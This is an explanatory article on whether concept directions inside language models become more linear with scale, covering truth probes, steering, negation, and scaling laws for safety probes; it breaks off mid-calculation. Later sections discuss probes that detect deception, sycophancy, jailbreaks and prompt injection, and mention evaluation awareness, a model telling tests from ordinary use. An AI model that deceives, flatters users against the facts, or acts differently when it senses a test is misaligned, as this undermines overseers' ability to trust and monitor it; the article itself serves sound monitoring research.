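# How the linearity of representations changes with model scale and training

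## What would it mean for a model's representations to become more linear?

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers many times, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. Partway through, many concepts that a person would recognise in the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether a noun is masculine or feminine, appear as directions. For example, the numbers shift one way when a statement is true and the opposite way when it is false. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models work like this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many methods for monitoring or controlling a model from the inside assume linear structure, so it matters whether that structure gets stronger or weaker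 as models get larger and train for longer.

### Activations and concept directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list that can contain several thousand numbers. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, and a model's size, such as "7 billion" or "70 billion", is its number of parameters. Training shows the model text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions, so the number of training tokens measures how long training has gone on. Some developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and comparing an early checkpoint with a late one isolates the effect of training time. To study the effect of size, researchers compare models from the same family,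 which one developer built to a similar recipe. The LLaMA-2 family, for example, has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find the direction for a concept, a researcher needs labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote thousands of simple statements to fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", half of the work being to make sure that the statements varied in little except their truth. They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at the closing punctuation mark, where the model seems to gather up information about the sentence as a whole. The simplest recipe from there is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

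θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result θ is a concept direction. It can also serve as the weights of a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. Logistic regression is the more common way to build a probe. It finds the weights that best predict the training labels, and these may point in a different direction from θ.

A made-up case in two dimensions shows why. Suppose that truth moves the activation along (1, 0), while some unrelated property, which varies a lot from statement to statement, moves it along (1, 1). In the difference of means the unrelated property averages out, leaving (1, 0). Logistic regression tends towards something more like (1, −1), because with those weights the unrelated property contributes 1 − 1 = 0 and truth still registers. Neither answer is a mistake. The vector (1, 0) describes how the activation moves when truth changes,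 and (1, −1) describes how to read truth off without interference. (Marks and Tegmark get the benefits of the second from the first by multiplying θ by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which is the old technique of linear discriminant analysis. They recommend it only when the test data resemble the training data.)

Steering uses a direction to change an activation rather than read it. The researcher adds a multiple of θ to the activation at some layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the direction has the effect its label suggests, the model's output changes accordingly. For example, the model might begin to treat a false statement as true.

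*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition of linearity. It considers pairs that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". A model represents the concept linearly if the difference vector for every such pair is a positive multiple of the same vector. Real models approximate this ideal to varying degrees, so "more linear" can mean closer to it.

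### Four properties under one name

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 200 open research questions. Question 31, in section 2.3.2 on how learned representations change with scale, is whether scaling makes the structure of representations "more, or less, linear". As it stands, the question has no single answer, because at least four different measurements could settle it.

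The most familiar sense of linearity is readability, or how well a linear probe predicts the concept on held-out examples. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For good probes, it is more useful to track the probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, because small changes in AUROC can be large changes in error. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99, for example, halves the error. High readability does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a successful probe as an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use.

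A concept is consistent across contexts if it has the same direction in each of them. To measure this, a researcher finds the direction separately in two settings, such as statements about cities and statements about numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This cosine is the abstraction score, written c below.

Measuring the effect on outputs requires an intervention, because the effect is causal. A convenient measure is how far the intervention moves log P("TRUE") − log P("FALSE"), the gap between the model's log probabilities for two opposite answers. Marks and Tegmark used this gap to find where LLaMA-2-13B stores truth. They gave the model a prompt asking it to judge the claim that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in activations from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the model towards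 "TRUE". The same measure works when a researcher adds a direction instead of swapping activations. Steerability is then how reliably adding the direction moves the gap the intended way.

The last property concerns the model's own calculation. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from Miles Davis to "trumpet", and it does so through many layers that are anything but linear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, could stand in for all of it:

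LRE(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, and the output should resemble the activation that the model decodes into its answer. The map is called a linear relational embedding. Hernandez and colleagues estimate W and b from the model's derivatives on eight examples, then measure faithfulness, which is how often the map's top next token matches the model's on new subjects. In GPT-J, an open model, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that the subjects alone largely predict which relations fall in that half.

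A fixed concept direction is the special case of an affine map where W is the identity and the model gets from subject to object by adding the same b every time, as in the word-vector arithmetic of king and queen. Hernandez and colleagues also tested this case, and it reproduced GPT-J's answers less faithfully than the full map did. So a relation can have a good affine map without having a single direction.

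### Do the four properties need separating?

At least some of these properties can reasonably be treated as one. Lee and colleagues describe work by Kiho Park and co-authors that starts from three readings of the hypothesis: all of a concept's difference vectors share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and co-authors showed that measuring angles in activation space with a particular inner product unifies the three. If that held throughout a network, anyone tracking readability across model sizes would also be tracking steerability.

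But the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model converts its activation into next-token probabilities. Researchers often intervene in much earlier layers. In the sentiment studies that Lee and colleagues review, both probing and steering work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the last layer.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement within activation space, while a probe is a function on that space. A computer stores both as lists of equal length, which hides the difference, but a change of coordinates affects them differently. Suppose we double the first entry of every activation in a simple network and adjust the next layer to keep the outputs the same. A displacement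 of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but probe weights of (1, 1) have to become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The two arrays were identical and now point in different directions, even though the network's behaviour hasn't changed.

This has practical consequences even within steering. Yao and colleagues point to a well-known experiment on refusal, in which the researchers added a vector to activations and, separately, erased the activations' component along it. The vector's length affects the result of adding but not of erasing. Anyone who compares the steerability of a small model and a large one by adding vectors therefore has to decide what counts as equal strength in each, which isn't necessary when comparing them by erasing.

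In practice, too, directions that classify a concept about equally well can differ in how much they affect a model's outputs. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes classify true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression does, including kinds of statement absent from the training data, but that the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's outputs. As the two-dimensional case above suggests, the best weights for reading a concept need not be the best vector for changing it.

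GPT-J can name the chief executives of many companies, but no affine map that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time. They scored the maps only on facts that the model got right, so missing knowledge does not explain the low match. The model retrieves these names in some way that multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant cannot reproduce.

How linear a property appears can depend heavily on how researchers define the concept. The standard example is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but in the same network they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. This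 complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models usually have more layers and longer activation vectors, so there is no "same layer" to compare, and every study has to choose a rule for matching layers.

### The abstraction score and probe transfer

Consistency deserves a closer look than the other properties, because a short formula connects it to something that people building probes care about: whether a probe fitted in one setting will work in another. Both the score and the formula appear in Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, where the running example is a network that sees squares and circles in red or blue. (Yang and colleagues write the score as α.) Let u₁ be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and u₂ the same difference among the blue shapes. Then

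c = (u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖)

At c = 1 the two difference vectors point in the same direction, and Yang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the exact definition of linearity that Jiang and colleagues use. At c = 0 the vectors are perpendicular, and the red direction carries no information about shape among the blue examples. At c = −1 the vectors point in opposite directions. The definition excludes this case because a single vector would then mean "square" in red and "circle" in blue.

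Something very similar happens in LLaMA-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark plotted the model's representations of true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y", then did the same for "x is smaller than y". In each set the true statements separated from the false ones, but the two separations ran in opposite directions. Either set alone would look like good evidence that the model represents truth linearly, yet a probe trained on one would label the other's true statements false and its false statements true.

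For intermediate values it helps to split the direction into two parts, one that stays the same in both contexts (call it S) and one that flips sign between them (D). The red direction is then proportional to S + D and the blue one to S − D. If S and D are perpendicular, as Yang and colleagues assume,

c = (‖S‖² − ‖D‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖D‖²)

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the context-dependent part has a third of the squared length of the shared part. This score is far above chance, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within two or three hundredths of zero.

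Now suppose that someone builds a probe from the red shapes and applies it to the blue ones. The probe is u₁ scaled to length 1. Measure the blue activations from the midpoint between the blue squares' average and the blue circles' average, so that the squares centre on +u₂/2 and the circles on −u₂/2. Projecting u₂/2 onto the probe gives c‖u₂‖/2, which is the average score of a blue square; a blue circle scores minus that on average. Individual shapes scatter around these averages with some spread σ. The probe gets a square wrong whenever scatter carries its score below zero. If the scatter follows a bell curve, then, writing u for the direction in the new context,

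error ≈ Φ(−c·‖u‖/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The ratio ‖u‖/2σ describes how well separated the classes are in the new context, relative to the spread along the probe. The table works the formula through for two values of it. The last column gives the probe error E, which follows from the same assumptions but is a different quantity from the share of examples that the probe misclassifies.

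| c | Misclassified, ‖u‖/2σ = 2 | Misclassified, ‖u‖/2σ = 4 | E, ‖u‖/2σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.079 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 0.921 |
| −1 | 97.7% | 99.997% | 0.998 |

The 2.3% figure appears twice among the positive scores because a probe with perfectly consistent directions and moderate separation transfers exactly as well as one with c = 0.5 and twice the separation. If probes transfer better in a larger model, the concept's directions may have become more aligned, or the classes may have moved further apart while the angle between the directions stayed the same. Transfer accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, so anyone claiming that the directions became more aligned has to report the cosine between them.

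The formula also makes some generous assumptions. It centres the blue shapes on their own midpoint, and finding that midpoint in practice requires labelled examples from the new context. Without them the probe keeps its old threshold, and if the change of context shifts every activation sideways, the real error can be much higher than the formula's. (This problem doesn't affect E, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples.) The cosine also depends on the choice of coordinates. Doubling the first coordinate, as we did earlier, turns the perpendicular pair (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Yao and colleagues show that coordinates inside a model's attention mechanism can be changed in this way without changing the model's output, so angles there are meaningless as facts about the model. The same freedom does not extend to the residual stream, the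 running vector to which each layer adds its result, where Marks and Tegmark took their measurements.

Yang and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic data, and the measured transfer error closely followed the formula's prediction as c changed during training. They also ran a looser test on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model from Google, using 18 bilingual concepts, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Based on the theory, they expected higher scores after removing one nonlinear step from the computation just before the activations they measured. The value of c rose for all 18 concepts, and probe transfer improved or held steady for 17. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average, a small effect in the predicted direction. Removing the step may well change the separation and the spread as well as the angle, so the experiment supports the link between c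 and transfer but doesn't isolate it.

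## Do concept directions hold across more situations in larger models?

Directions that represent the truth of simple statements seem to hold across more situations in larger models. Marks and Tegmark compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that probes trained on one kind of statement classify other kinds more accurately in the larger models. Two truth directions that are nearly opposite in the 13B model align in the 70B model. It is less clear how much of this is due to size. The larger model also does not always respond more strongly when researchers shift its activations along these directions.

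### The statements

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something else that correlates with truth. For example, it could score well on hundreds of sentences like "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" by detecting whether the city and country are associated with each other. Marks and Tegmark chose datasets that would expose this mistake. Inserting "not" into each of their 1,496 statements about cities reverses its truth but doesn't change the association between the names. They also negated their 354 statements about the English translations of Spanish words. Two more datasets, of 1,980 statements each, compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". Others join two city statements with "and" or "or".

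They also used three messier collections from other researchers, the largest with about 32,000 statements. They added a control set unrelated to truth. The control set contains 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained on this set detects plausible text, so it is a useful baseline for probes meant to detect truth.

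Truth stands out more in these statements than it would in ordinary text because the templates are so uniform. The range of numbers also helps because it leaves out small ones. LLaMA-13B represents one and ten as much further apart than fifty and sixty, and when the statements included small numbers, the size of the numbers dominated the plots.

### From surface features to a common direction

Marks and Tegmark first applied principal component analysis to the activations, without using the truth labels. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They plotted each statement by its position along the first two directions and coloured it by whether it was true. If the colours separate, truth, or something closely tied to it, is among the largest sources of variation in the dataset.

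The three models differ most clearly when a plot combines the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 7B model, the statements group by surface features of the text rather than by truth. In the 13B model, true statements separate from false ones within each set, but the two sets do so in opposite directions. In the 70B model, both sets separate along the same direction.

The 13B result looks odd until one considers what else the model might represent. Suppose that it has one direction for truth and another for whether the first number is the bigger of the two. Among "larger than" statements the first number is bigger in exactly the true ones, and among "smaller than" statements in exactly the false ones. Write S for the truth direction and D for the bigger-first direction. The difference between true and false is then S + D in one set and S − D in the other, which is the same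 split that we used to interpret the abstraction score c. If D is perpendicular to S and three times as long,

c = (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8

and the plot shows two nearly opposite separations. If S is three times as long as D, c is 0.8 and the separations nearly coincide.

On this account, both models could contain both directions, and the stronger one changes between 13B and 70B. Marks and Tegmark propose a general version, in which models represent truth alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. If they are right, a probe trained on statements together with their opposites should transfer better, because these opposing correlations cancel out. Such probes do transfer better. Marks and Tegmark interpret the whole progression as a move from surface features towards more general concepts.

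But a similar change happens across the layers of a single model. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for city statements and for negated city statements are opposite in the early layers, then become perpendicular, and eventually align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers compute something like "close association" and that later layers compute a more abstract concept. So a researcher who examines one layer per model could find opposite directions in one model and aligned directions in another only because the directions align at an earlier layer in the second model.

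### Transfer between kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark measured transfer by training each probe on one dataset, or on a dataset and its opposite, and testing it on the others. They centred each dataset's activations and fixed the threshold at zero, so a shift in the activations between datasets doesn't misplace the threshold as long as true and false statements are equally common.

Average accuracy on the unseen datasets rose with model size. At 13B and 70B, every type of probe trained on the two sets of number comparisons was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, a topic with no obvious connection to numbers. The type of probe mattered more at 7B, where difference-of-means probes were less accurate than logistic regression probes. Probes trained on the plausibility control did poorly overall, and worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable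 than false ones, so the truth probes must be detecting more than plausibility.

Larger models also store more facts, which could improve transfer by moving true and false statements further apart without changing the angle between the directions. The plots of number comparisons are therefore better evidence of alignment than the accuracies, because they show the directions themselves and comparing two numbers doesn't require facts about the world.

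### Does pushing along the direction have more effect?

For the causal tests, Marks and Tegmark gave the models a prompt with two Spanish–English statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. They recorded P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) and averaged it over the true statements (call this A) and over the false ones (B). Next they added a truth direction to the activations of the false statements, at the positions where their swapping experiments had located truth, and recorded the new average, B′. The normalized indirect effect, or NIE, is the share of the original gap that the intervention closes:

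NIE = (B′ − B) / (A − B)

An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives an equivalent measure for making the model label them FALSE. The table shows the results for the 13B and 70B models, where LR is logistic regression and DM is difference of means.

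| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 70B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | LR | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | DM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | LR | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | DM | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | LR | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | DM | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
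| Larger and smaller than | LR | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | DM | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Plausibility control | LR | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Plausibility control | DM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Every logistic-regression direction has more effect at 70B than at 13B, often several times more. The difference-of-means directions already worked well at 13B and show no consistent change. Excluding the control, five of their eight values fall, four by 0.04 or less, and three rise by 0.22 to 0.50. On the cities data, truth appears to become far more steerable with size when tested with logistic regression, but slightly less so with difference of means.

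Part of the gain for logistic regression may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions. They scaled each one so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. Let m be the vector from the false average to the true average, and φ the angle between m and the probe's direction. Only the component of m along the probe's direction affects the score, so the scaled vector has length ‖m‖ cos φ. A difference-of-means probe points along m, so its scaled vector is m itself. A logistic-regression probe at 60° to m gets a vector half as long as m, and that vector's component along m is only a quarter as long as m. If the logistic-regression directions lie closer to m at 70B than at 13B, they would steer better at 70B even if both models used truth in the same way.

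At 13B, the control, a difference-of-means direction for plausible text, moved the model's labels about as much as some truth directions did. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations, which makes this less surprising. At 70B, the same kind of direction could still make the model label false statements as true, but its NIE for turning true into false was only 0.27, compared with at least 0.89 for every truth direction. In that respect, the larger model separates truth from plausibility more clearly.

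This evidence comes from two models in one family, tested on one topic. Marks and Tegmark's causal table does not include the 7B model, where the plots and transfer tests suggest that the biggest changes begin. The token positions used for the interventions may also not be equivalent across models. The 7B and 13B models gather information about a statement at its closing punctuation for both cities and translations, but the 70B model does so for cities and not translations. The interventions all used translations, so they may have missed some of what the 70B model computes about those statements, which would lower its NIE regardless of the direction's quality.

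### Places and dates

Unlike truth, which has two values, places and dates vary continuously. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through the same three sizes of LLaMA-2. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activation at the last token of each name or headline. A probe's R² is the share of variation in the correct answers that it accounts for.

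| Dataset | R² at 7B | R² at 13B | R² at 70B | Held-out penalty at 7B | at 13B | at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.093 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.171 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
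| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

R² rises with each increase in model size in every dataset, so probes predict places and dates more accurately in larger models. Small neural networks used as probes never beat linear probes by more than 0.02 in R².

The last three columns are about consistency. A probe could predict latitude quite well by adding up separate directions for "in France", "in Brazil" and so on, even if the model had no direction for latitude. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country, state, decade or similar block out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on it. They scored each prediction by its proximity error, the share of entities whose predictions land closer to the correct answer than it does (chance is 0.5). The penalty in the table is the proximity error on left-out blocks minus the error on the same blocks when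 the training data included examples from them.

From 7B to 70B, this penalty grows in four of the six datasets and barely changes in the other two, whereas it should shrink if larger models had more general directions for place and time. The error on unseen blocks is lower at 70B in all six, but the difference is tiny for world places, and in the other five it arises only because the 70B model starts from lower errors. Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole types of entity, for example testing on one kind of place after training on the others. That penalty shrank for US places, historical figures and headlines, stayed about level for world and New York places, and grew for entertainment. Proximity error doesn't measure angles directly, so these results don't rule out some change in the angles, but they show no sign of the steady convergence that the truth data suggest.

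When the probes made errors on blocks of data they hadn't been trained on, they tended to place a country correctly relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested six models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Readability also increased with size in these models, but they did much worse than LLaMA-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the difference comes from the training data, since Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion.

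### Negation in other models

Later work on truth has concentrated on the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that flips when the statement contains "not". They are the S and D of the number comparisons, except that Bürger and colleagues estimated them from data. In Llama 3 8B, t_G ranked almost all true statements above false ones in both forms. Along t_P the affirmative statements separated correctly and the negated ones almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up t_G + t_P, which explains why such probes often fail on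 negations.

Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 27B. These models differ in too many ways to compare them by size. But in Llama 3 8B, both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along t_G and not along t_P, so an 8B model from the next generation already has the common direction that appeared only at 70B in LLaMA-2.

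Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared models of different sizes directly. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 |

Within each generation the larger model does better, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark. But going from LLaMA-2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, which is barely larger, brings as much improvement as going from 7B to 13B, so Bao and colleagues describe the trend in terms of capability. After instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, the direction also held on the last topic, though the model's size had not changed.

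The pass mark, an AUROC above 0.5, was also very low. Roughly, a model passes a topic if its affirmative and negated directions are less than 90° apart, so the scores show the sign of c but little about its value. Bao and colleagues did not test whether the directions affect outputs.

Their choice of layer also matters. They probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were most widely separated relative to their spread. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of the instruction-tuned version and estimated how much of the truth-related variation lies along t_G and t_P. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.10 and 0.38. If we treat the two directions as perpendicular and the shares as squared lengths, c is about −0.6. At layer 12 both shares were about 0.33, which puts c near 0, and by the middle layers t_G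 dominated. Consistent with this shift, probes trained on plain city statements misclassified almost all negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers.

So the Llama 3.1 8B model may have scored four out of six partly because layer 12 falls in the middle of this change. Measured a few layers later, it might have passed all six. A fair comparison by size would measure c at every layer of each model and compare the highest values, or the depth at which c turns positive.

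### Harder statements and different prompts

Negation is a mild change of situation, and Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement, using four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple city statements transferred to negations and conjunctions, but much less well to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on counting statements with only two names reached an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-name version. A probe trained on the five-name version itself reached 0.82, so the model did have linearly readable information about those statements, but in a direction that training on the easier statements didn't find.

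Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put a question before each statement asking whether it was correct, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Different phrasings of the question, however, gave closely aligned directions. Including the question also helped probes transfer from arithmetic to facts. For example, probes trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly without the question but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

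Directions for concepts related to truth overlap only partly. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared a direction for lying with one for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The lying direction was built the same way as Marks and Tegmark's truth direction. In the attention heads that mattered most to both, the cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.43 to 0.81.

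These experiments show where directions stop transferring in small and mid-sized models, but whether directions transfer more widely in larger models is mostly untested. One hint about sensitivity to the prompt comes from a probe for a concept other than truth. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) includes a failed prediction, written before its author had read the relevant data, that a difference in how the prompt is rendered would matter more at larger scale.

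## How much does readability improve with model size?

Linear probes usually read concepts more accurately in larger models, and in the most extensive data the error falls by a roughly constant percentage each time model size doubles. That percentage varies a lot. When a single-layer linear probe classifies short factual statements as true or false, its error falls by 28% per doubling in one model family and by 4% in another. Both figures come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which varied model size, model family, task, number of labels and type of probe together. There is much less evidence for an earlier claim that a similar law holds for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

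### Data that leave room for improvement

To compare sizes, researchers need a task on which even the largest model's probe makes mistakes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to tell honest answers from answers given under instructions to deceive. The probes' AUROCs were 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000, respectively. With 400 test examples, differences this small are within the sampling error, so we can't tell from these results whether readability improves with size.

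Wu and Wei found the same problem in public safety datasets. A classifier that sees only which words a text contains reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 datasets where they could score it. With 32 labels, a probe on a 7B model reached at least 0.90 on half of them. They therefore built six datasets of up to a million examples from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the text that decides the label.

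| Task | What the pair shares | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The subject and the sentence template | The answer, such as whether Bruce Darnell served in the US Army or the Marine Corps |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the user's claim is true |
| Policy violation | A piece of content | The policy clause shown with it, which the content breaks in only one example |
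| General harm | As much of a request's wording as possible | The words that make the request harmful or harmless |
| Jailbreak | Text that pushes the model to comply, and a refusal | The harmful or harmless request inside that text |
| Prompt injection | A document, e-mail or tool output, and a refusal | The harmful or harmless request inside it |

The six tasks provide closer to three independent sources of evidence, because the truth and sycophancy tasks use the same facts and the last three tasks use the same requests.

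In the truth data, Wu and Wei kept all statements about one relation, such as where people were born, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Each truth probe is therefore tested only on kinds of fact it wasn't trained on, so a fall in its error can reflect more consistent directions as well as better separation.

Wu and Wei trained two probes on each of 20 base models (models without instruction tuning). The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe, a logistic regression on one layer's activation at the final prompt token. They chose the layer from a fixed set of relative depths, so within a family they had no more layers to choose from in deeper models than in shallower ones.

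The other probe, CC++, uses all layers. It scores each token with a weighted sum of activations from every layer, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. It can combine a different direction from each layer, and taking a maximum is not a linear operation. On Qwen2.5-7B it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe. Wu and Wei derived their formulas with the all-layer probe, then checked them with the last-token probe.

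### The size law

For each model, Wu and Wei trained probes on ten numbers of labels, from 32 to one million, and tested them on 36,000 examples. With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe on truth falls from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 in the largest, with 72 billion. A power law describes the seven sizes well:

E(N) = A·N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22

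Here N is the number of parameters in billions, so A is the fitted error at 1 billion parameters. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.86, a reduction of 14%. Halving the error requires a model about 25 times as large. Every model's error is within 0.012 of the line.

On this task, the last-token probe, which is linear and reads one layer, does worse than the all-layer probe in small models but improves faster with model size. Its error is about 0.26 at 0.5B parameters and falls to within 0.005 of the all-layer probe's at 72B. Its exponent is 0.28, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.82, and halving the error takes a model about 12 times as large. When Wu and Wei replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network reading the same layer, AUROC changed by less than 0.005 on average.

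### Why AUROC can seem to saturate

Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, steady improvement can look like a plateau. Under the fitted law, each doubling of model size removes 14% of the all-layer probe's remaining error (1 − AUROC), so the error follows a straight line on log-log axes. The AUROC gain per doubling shrinks from 0.024 between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to 0.009 between 36 and 72 billion.

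Separation offers a third view. If the probe's scores for true and false statements followed bell curves of equal spread, the AUROC would fix the distance between the two averages, measured in spreads:

| Parameters | AUROC | Probe error E | Separation, in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.829 | 0.171 | 1.34 |
| 5 billion | 0.896 | 0.104 | 1.78 |
| 50 billion | 0.937 | 0.063 | 2.16 |

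The AUROC and error columns come from the fitted law. The second tenfold increase in size adds less to AUROC than the first (0.041, compared with 0.067), but both multiply the error by 0.61 and add similar amounts to the separation (0.44, then 0.38). So readability shows no sign here of having stopped improving by 50 billion parameters.

This also means that, despite the good fit, the seven models can show that error falls steadily but not that it follows a power law. A curve in which separation grows by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size could match the power law at 0.5 and 50 billion parameters and differ from it by only 0.004 in error at 5 billion. That difference is smaller than the scatter of the real models.

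The trend also holds for a second metric, the share of positives a probe misses when it flags 1% of negatives. Wu and Wei refitted their formulas to this metric, and the fits were about as close as those for AUROC. The metric matters for monitoring a deployed model, where a probe has to catch harmful cases without raising many false alarms.

### How many labels a probe needs

A probe trained on few labels does worse than the model's representations allow. Wu and Wei treat E(N) as a floor that the error approaches as the number of labels D grows. With no labels, the error is 0.5, the level of guessing. They write the error as the floor plus the part of the distance from 0.5 that the labels haven't yet covered:

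E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The fraction of the distance covered is one half when the number of labels, D, equals B/√N. For Qwen2.5 on truth with the all-layer probe, B is 3,400. Because of the square root, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same fraction.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the calculation runs:

- The floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098.
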